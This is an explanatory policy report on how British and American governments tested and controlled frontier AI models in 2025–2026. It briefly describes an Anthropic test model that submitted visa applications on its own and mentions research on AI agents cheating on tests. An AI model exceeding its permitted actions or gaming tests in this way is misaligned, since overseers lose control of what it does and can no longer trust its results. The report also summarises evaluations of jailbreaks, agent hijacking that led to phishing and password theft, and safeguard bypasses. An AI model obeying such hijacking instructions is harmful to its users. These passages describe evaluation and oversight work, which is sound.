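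A later exchange in the House of Lords showed that the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model. One peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The release was not necessarily reckless, since every model the institute has tested has had some weakness of this kind and Anthropic may have fixed the worst of them.

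The delay fits deregulation and the pursuit of growth better than securitization, because a government that treated AI as a threat to the nation would have had good reason to take powers over it in 2025.

### A cybersecurity law instead

By autumn 2026 ministers were ready to legislate, though not through an AI bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

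The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the bill against loss of control as well as cyberattacks. They would also consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also planning how to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the bill, leaving the details to secondary legislation after consulting industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, 2026).

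Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment went much further than its publicity suggested. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties. Smith complained that the government had introduced these powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine them. She also worried that Britain would lose access to foreign models, citing research that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there compared with the United States.

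Her criticism of the timing is fair, though how far the powers reach will depend on the secondary legislation. The choice of law matters more for securitization. After two years without an AI bill, the government first sought legal powers over frontier developers in a bill to defend infrastructure from attack. President Biden had similarly based his reporting duty on a defence statute. A cybersecurity law gives ministers a reason to examine a model that could shut down a hospital, but not one that discriminates against job applicants. The bill still had to pass through Parliament in the normal way, so it does not meet the test of exceptional powers.

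MPs wanted a broader law. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release. It also wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

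The committee had itself recently struggled to hold the institute to account. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs were away (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, which they could still refuse.

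## What changed when the US institute was renamed?

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This change removed social harms from its mission and added the study of foreign rivals' AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little changed except the vocabulary. A more important change than either renaming came in June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

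### Lutnick's statement

British ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in their institute's name, but Lutnick chose a name with neither word. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he said the centre would ensure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

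Lutnick called national security a pretext for regulation but kept it as the reason for testing. His complaint also misdescribed the institute, which wrote voluntary guidance and could not censor anything or block a release. Biden had required developers to report to the government, but another part of the Commerce Department ran that program, and the requirement had ended in January. Lutnick may have been referring to the institute's work on labelling AI-made content when he spoke of "censorship", though he gave no example.

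Lutnick kept the institute and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, although the statement sounds like deregulation. A government that wanted only to deregulate could have closed the institute, which had no founding statute and very little money.

### The mission before and after

Lutnick gave the centre six tasks, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed in late 2026. For the US AISI, the comparison below uses Akin Gump's summary of the institute's first remit, Biden's October 2024 memorandum and Nextgov's account of the plans of its first director, Elizabeth Kelly.

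| Subject | US AISI | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Main government contact; voluntary agreements | The same |
| Guidance | Voluntary, on safety and testing | Voluntary, on security |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that act on their own | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical examples |
| Discrimination and privacy | Part of the remit | Not mentioned |
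| AI-made content | Ways to authenticate it, such as watermarks | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US "dominance" of standards |

The centre kept most of the institute's testing role. Biden's memorandum, still in force in June 2025, had put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests, and Lutnick gave the centre the same role. The institute's taskforce on national security risks, set up in November 2024, also survived. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it was still expanding in May 2026.

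The words "safety", "discrimination" and "privacy" do not appear in the six tasks. This is displacement of civil concerns, but mostly in wording rather than in practice, because the institute's published tests of OpenAI's o1 model had not covered bias or privacy either.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is harder to interpret. It could exclude loss of control, which is difficult to demonstrate before it happens. But Lutnick's three subjects were only examples, and the centre's researchers have since written about AI agents that cheat on tests, which can happen without a hostile actor.

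The tasks on foreign AI are the clearest additions. In Corry's terms, a mission that refers to "adversary" systems is closer to defence than to risk management. But the centre must also track how many people use foreign models and who is ahead in international competition, which are ordinary interests of a commerce department. Resisting foreign regulation fits with deregulation, while seeking to dominate standards is in line with industrial policy.

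Some work continued under all three names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. They announced their partnership in February 2025, when the centre was called the US AISI, and Scale released the test in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover realistic chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to begin with.

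### Money and leadership

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The US AISI's first budget was up to $10 million, so the new tasks came with little or no extra money. As far as funding goes, this is evidence against securitization, at least for this body.

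The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration picked a former Anthropic researcher named Burns and reversed the decision within days. The Associated Press says Burns was hired and then fired. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, describes a change of plan, and her outlet withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models at the time, which may explain the reversal. Chris Fall took the job instead and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

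Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement would weaken the centre's independence, but its bearing on securitization depends on whether the office is civilian, like that of the president's science adviser, or focused on security, like the national cyber director's.

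### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan required the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The centre began with DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private tests that the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies.

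The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The security results were worse for DeepSeek:

- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
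- **Jailbreaking:** with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking and jailbreaking results would matter to any business choosing a model, but other parts of the evaluation were less fair. One heading states that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the evidence is that one American model cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. The propaganda test covered only the Chinese government's claims, so it could not show whether American models repeat their own government's. Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks, although keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them.

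Lutnick went well beyond the evidence when he said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", because the centre had tested AI from only one foreign company. He also said that "American AI dominates". Since the same press release contained both a security warning and a promotion of American AI, industrial policy is as good an explanation as securitization.

### GLM-5.2 and later Chinese models

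The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 and one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more careful in tone than the 2025 press release. It describes GLM-5.2 as "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It rates the model as equal in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and equal in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

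To compare models over time, they used item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On their scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
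|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

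GLM-5.2 scored far below the newest American models in hacking and programming. It scored almost as well as they did in science and mathematics, where the tests had become too easy to reveal differences between the models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. It refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it.

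The centre tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test Z.ai's online service, but it reached the American models through their developers' services. For the safeguard tests, those services included extra filters that the public versions also have, while GLM-5.2 had none. The centre acknowledged that testing Z.ai's service might give different results. There is a good reason for its choice, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without any filter, but the results are less informative about the safety of Z.ai's service for ordinary customers.

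For the ability tests, the centre turned those filters off on the American models to measure the most they could do. Their scores therefore overstate how much help with hacking an ordinary user would get.

In other respects the centre treated Z.ai fairly. It used the developer's recommended settings, including a prompt, and found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. It also reproduced two of the developer's results to check for errors. It disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the centre's private programming test.

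British results point the same way. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent. But if the US centre existed to advertise American superiority, it probably would not have published evidence of such a short lead.

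### What stopped in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre would continue testing models internally, according to the Journal's account as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, which came amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the instruction concerned the capabilities of leading models.

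The centre still published some of its work. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story. That month, UK AISI and CAISI also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps a person with a harmful task. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

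NIST's list includes no public report devoted to an American model after June 2026. But the last reports clearly of this kind came from the US AISI's joint tests with Britain in late 2024, so the centre had apparently published none for well over a year before the pause. Officials may have stopped reports that were still in preparation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and those tests could have led to public findings.

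Some results for American models still came out indirectly. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Mythos Preview's score for building browser attacks, although Mythos was one of the models that worried officials. Either the pause had ended by July or it never covered comparisons in reports on Chinese models.

If the Journal's account is right, this is evidence of securitization under the secrecy test, because a security official restricted what a civilian body could publish. A proportionate response would have withheld hazardous details and published the conclusions. Officials could reply that attackers can use even a score to choose a model, but by that reasoning the Mythos figures should have stayed secret too. Rivalry inside the government may partly explain the restriction. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that Trump's order gave a new group work the centre was already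 doing.

Some members of Congress questioned the restriction. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre, but argued that openness also served security because the centre's public findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. By August, others in Congress were asking about the missing reports.

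### Super intelligence

The second renaming followed from President Trump's preference for a different term. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies were to say "super intelligence" or "SI" instead, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

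AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems, but Trump applied the term to all AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him calling "superintelligence" "a much more accurate term" and adding that the technology might sometimes be "too super". Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who avoided his term "the enemy".

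The centre's six tasks hardly changed. Officials replaced "AI" with "SI" but kept the same three examples of demonstrable risks, the duties concerning adversaries' systems and the opposition to foreign regulation. They even left in "Department of Defense", although Trump had given the Pentagon the additional title of Department of War a year earlier. A word-count study like Guo and Zhang's could therefore show a dramatic shift in American policy that autumn even though the centre's work was the same as before.

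The unchanged text of the six tasks can also mislead. It still put the centre in charge of unclassified tests for national security risks, although the centre had lost its presidential mandate for those tests when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum.

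## Did the testing of frontier models move to security agencies?

Part of the testing process did. Since June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has been responsible for deciding which new AI models are good enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre kept its own agreements with developers and still tests unreleased models. Both programmes are voluntary for developers. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls that drove two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks, so other companies may feel less free to refuse than they officially are.

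### The first testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AISI in August 2024. In these memoranda of understanding, each company promised access to its major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

The US AISI ran its first tests jointly with the UK AISI, under a partnership the two governments had signed in April 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published results for both in late 2024. The American team gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best of the other models solved 35%. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

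Security agencies joined the testing of frontier models through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that the US AISI set up in November 2024, a month after Biden's memorandum divided the testing among several agencies. Its first members included the NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

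### New terms under Trump

Companies kept giving the institute access after it became CAISI in June 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased advanced models. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

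NIST described how the testing now worked but did not list what had changed. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so the government handled more dangerous versions than any customer would get. Specialists from other agencies could take part in the tests and gave feedback through TRAINS, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. By May 2026, an NSA specialist could therefore help test an unreleased model under an agreement that a civilian office had negotiated.

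Few people expected the centre to be this busy. According to Axios, observers thought at the start of Trump's term that it would shift its focus from AI safety to speeding up AI.

### How the June 2026 order works

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May the White House was planning an executive order under which the NSA might run classified tests of models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). One draft gave agencies 90 days to test each model. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed the order hours before the planned announcement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the postponed one, but the signed version limits testing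 to 30 days.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the new process. It covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", and a developer would go through it in five steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks.
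3. The NSA director decides whether the model is above a threshold, which is also classified.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and officials choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix their weaknesses first.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Breaking Defense (2026) and others summarised the period as 30 days before publication, which understates the possible delay.

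| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the benchmarks and framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps design both; leads a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and fix software flaws |
| CISA | Helps design both; advises on which models are covered; issues cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies |
| National cyber director | Advises on the design and on which models are covered |
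| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the design only |

The NSA does not run the whole programme, since Treasury and CISA, both civilian bodies, also have a part in it. But Trump did not require the NSA director to consult the Commerce Department about a particular model, although the department's centre had more experience of testing unreleased commercial models than any other civilian office.

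One sentence in the order is ambiguous because it gives "such a determination" to the NSA director right after mentioning both the threshold and the sharing of test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads this as the power to decide which models are covered. Senator Budd, in a letter published by his office, read it as the power to decide when to share results. If both readings are right, one intelligence official holds both powers.

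Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". However, the bar on licensing does not affect any power that officials have under other laws.

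### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline two days earlier. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials took companies through the final version the next day, and those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

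According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would review it. The officials encouraged companies to send models that were almost ready for release, which would give reviewers a realistic product to test but leave developers little time to fix serious problems.

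The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to explain if its purpose is to protect the public from AI-assisted hacking. Early testing would be more useful for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. The exclusion looks more like industrial policy or deregulation, since it spares American open-weight developers a delay that their Chinese competitors do not face.

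Classifying the benchmarks makes sense, because hackers could learn from them which techniques worry the NSA. That reason does not apply to the framework, which the order did not classify and which contains rules on confidentiality, access and partners. The official who spoke to Axios replied that an unclassified document was not necessarily one to "broadcast". Smaller companies complained that they could not tell whether a model they were building would qualify or who would get early access to their rivals' models.

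The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the design because the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges each model against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would use some of a 30-day window, but the proposal shows that the government could allow independent checks while keeping its benchmarks secret.

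### The NSA as tester and customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba did not name any companies or claim that the NSA had received an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the new programme was fully working.

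If Kosiba mostly meant the first two kinds of access, he was describing ordinary procurement. In his memorandum of 5 June, Trump had told intelligence agencies to adopt the newest models without delay. The NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally, partly to test the defences of American military networks and partly to see how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

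This gives the NSA a conflict of interest that the Commerce centre does not have, because the agency both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When it finds that a new model can exploit an unknown flaw in common software, it may want the flaw fixed, or it may want to use the flaw first. The clearinghouse under Treasury should favour fixing flaws, but outsiders cannot check which the NSA chooses.

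### Is access voluntary in practice?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

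Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another American company, whose researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards. CyberScoop identifies the company as Amazon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic thought the flaws were minor and also present in other companies' models.

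The Commerce Department has often used letters of this kind to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for a particular Chinese customer. Lawyers at Mayer Brown explain that Lutnick's use of one was new in several ways. The department had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied it to all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that he had exceeded his powers.

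Lutnick began to relax the restrictions on 26 June, when he let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group first at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

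In return, Anthropic agreed to cooperate more closely with the government. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick listed measures the company had agreed to, beginning with proactive work on security problems. GovCon Wire describes four commitments to the government, including one on evaluation before release. Anthropic also built new filters, which it said would block the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. The Commerce centre stress-tested these filters.

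Access is therefore voluntary in law but less so in practice, because a developer that declines to show the government a model now knows that officials can remove a finished product from the market by private letter. Ropes & Gray had already warned about a gentler pressure, in which a voluntary scheme becomes the expected standard once most competitors have joined. Some cooperation is probably still sincere. Anthropic itself asked for stronger government testing in 2025, and a company may want the NSA to find a dangerous weakness before a criminal does.

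The episode is mixed evidence of securitization. Lutnick used a national security power in a way that lawyers considered unprecedented, and the government did not publish his order when he issued it. But he runs a civilian department, and he lifted the restrictions after 18 days, once the company had fixed the specific problem, as one would expect of a proportionate response. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, describes disorder rather than a plan and attributes it to "contradictory impulses on regulating AI" and cuts to the agencies responsible.

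### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

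The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification but did not discuss new rules.

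On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies' promises. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remained voluntary and that no date applied to the audits themselves. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before any audit had begun.

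Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy looks like a clear transfer of authority to security officials, but the task force's methods fit that description less well. Auditors, board committees and internal controls come from company law and financial regulation, and Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he may also let the industry set up its own standards body, as American stockbrokers have had for decades. Two of the task force's four leaders run civilian agencies. Its second and third subjects also go well beyond hacking, and a model that applies for visas by itself is a control problem that involves no enemy.

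Michael's reporting system would make a Pentagon official the first to hear about accidents at civilian companies, whereas Biden's reporting requirement had sent similar information to the Commerce Department.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told both the NSA and the Commerce centre that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in everyday use but thought they plausibly could with enough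 computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

It is unclear whether every company paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were not affected. They announced restrictions on who could see the findings, but no pause. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

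If the reports are right, the NSA went beyond testing and tried to influence what civilian companies study as well as what they release. But cryptography is a special case, because making and breaking codes is the agency's oldest job. In the early 1980s it ran a voluntary scheme in which academics sent it their cryptography papers before publication. The December request is therefore weaker evidence about general AI policy than a similar request about, say, chatbot research would be. The NSA also published a warning that month and told organisations how to upgrade their encryption, as an agency concerned with protecting the public should.

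VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or the legal power officials used. Anthropic's two models are the only publicly documented case of a forced withdrawal, and a civilian department ordered it. If there were others, the government has been running something close to the licensing system Trump said he was not creating.

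### Security takeover or revived safety testing?

Four facts support the view that security agencies took over testing: the NSA director has power over which models are covered, the framework is unpublished, the intelligence chief heads the task force, and the Commerce centre was told to pause its public reports. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the June order as adding a new national security agenda to the administration's campaign against regulation. Ropes & Gray stresses that Trump gave the leading role in evaluating commercial AI to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

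The other interpretation is that the technology prompted the change. For most of 2025 the administration wanted fewer rules for AI, and it changed course after Mythos showed how well a model could hack software. AI safety researchers had mainly asked for models to be tested before release in 2023, and by late 2026 a president who had revoked Biden's order was asking for both testing and outside auditors. Hacking is also the subject the NSA knows best. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. That is too strong given the Commerce centre's record, but no civilian office has comparable resources.

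The second reading better explains why testing expanded in 2026, while the first better explains how the government organised it. New cyber capabilities were a good reason to involve the NSA, but not to hide the rules on confidentiality and trusted partners or to leave the Commerce Department out of decisions on individual models. Deregulation also influenced the approach, as the administration avoided legislation and mandatory tests. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them.

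The Commerce centre has lost influence but still tests frontier models. It has agreements with at least five developers, convenes TRAINS and still publishes evaluations of Chinese models. It also tests for dangers that the June order does not mention. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never reach the NSA's threshold, and this small civilian office would then be mainly responsible for finding the problem before release.

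## What did the Pentagon's 2025 contracts buy?

In 2025, while the Commerce Department's centre was testing frontier models, the Pentagon became a customer for them. In June and July it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It initially committed only about $2 million to each company, which paid for experiments rather than finished systems. Military use of commercial AI then grew quickly, and in May 2026 eight companies agreed to put their products on classified networks.

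### The four awards

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces, made all four awards. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists those to Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase. In a press release on July 14, the CDAO (2025) named the fourth company as xAI, which presumably used AIQ Phase to sign the contract.

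The notices describe the work in almost identical terms. Each company would "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work such as managing staff and supplies. The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI agent carries out a multi-step task. The notices do not mention any particular weapon or mission. OpenAI called its award a pilot programme and gave health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence as examples.

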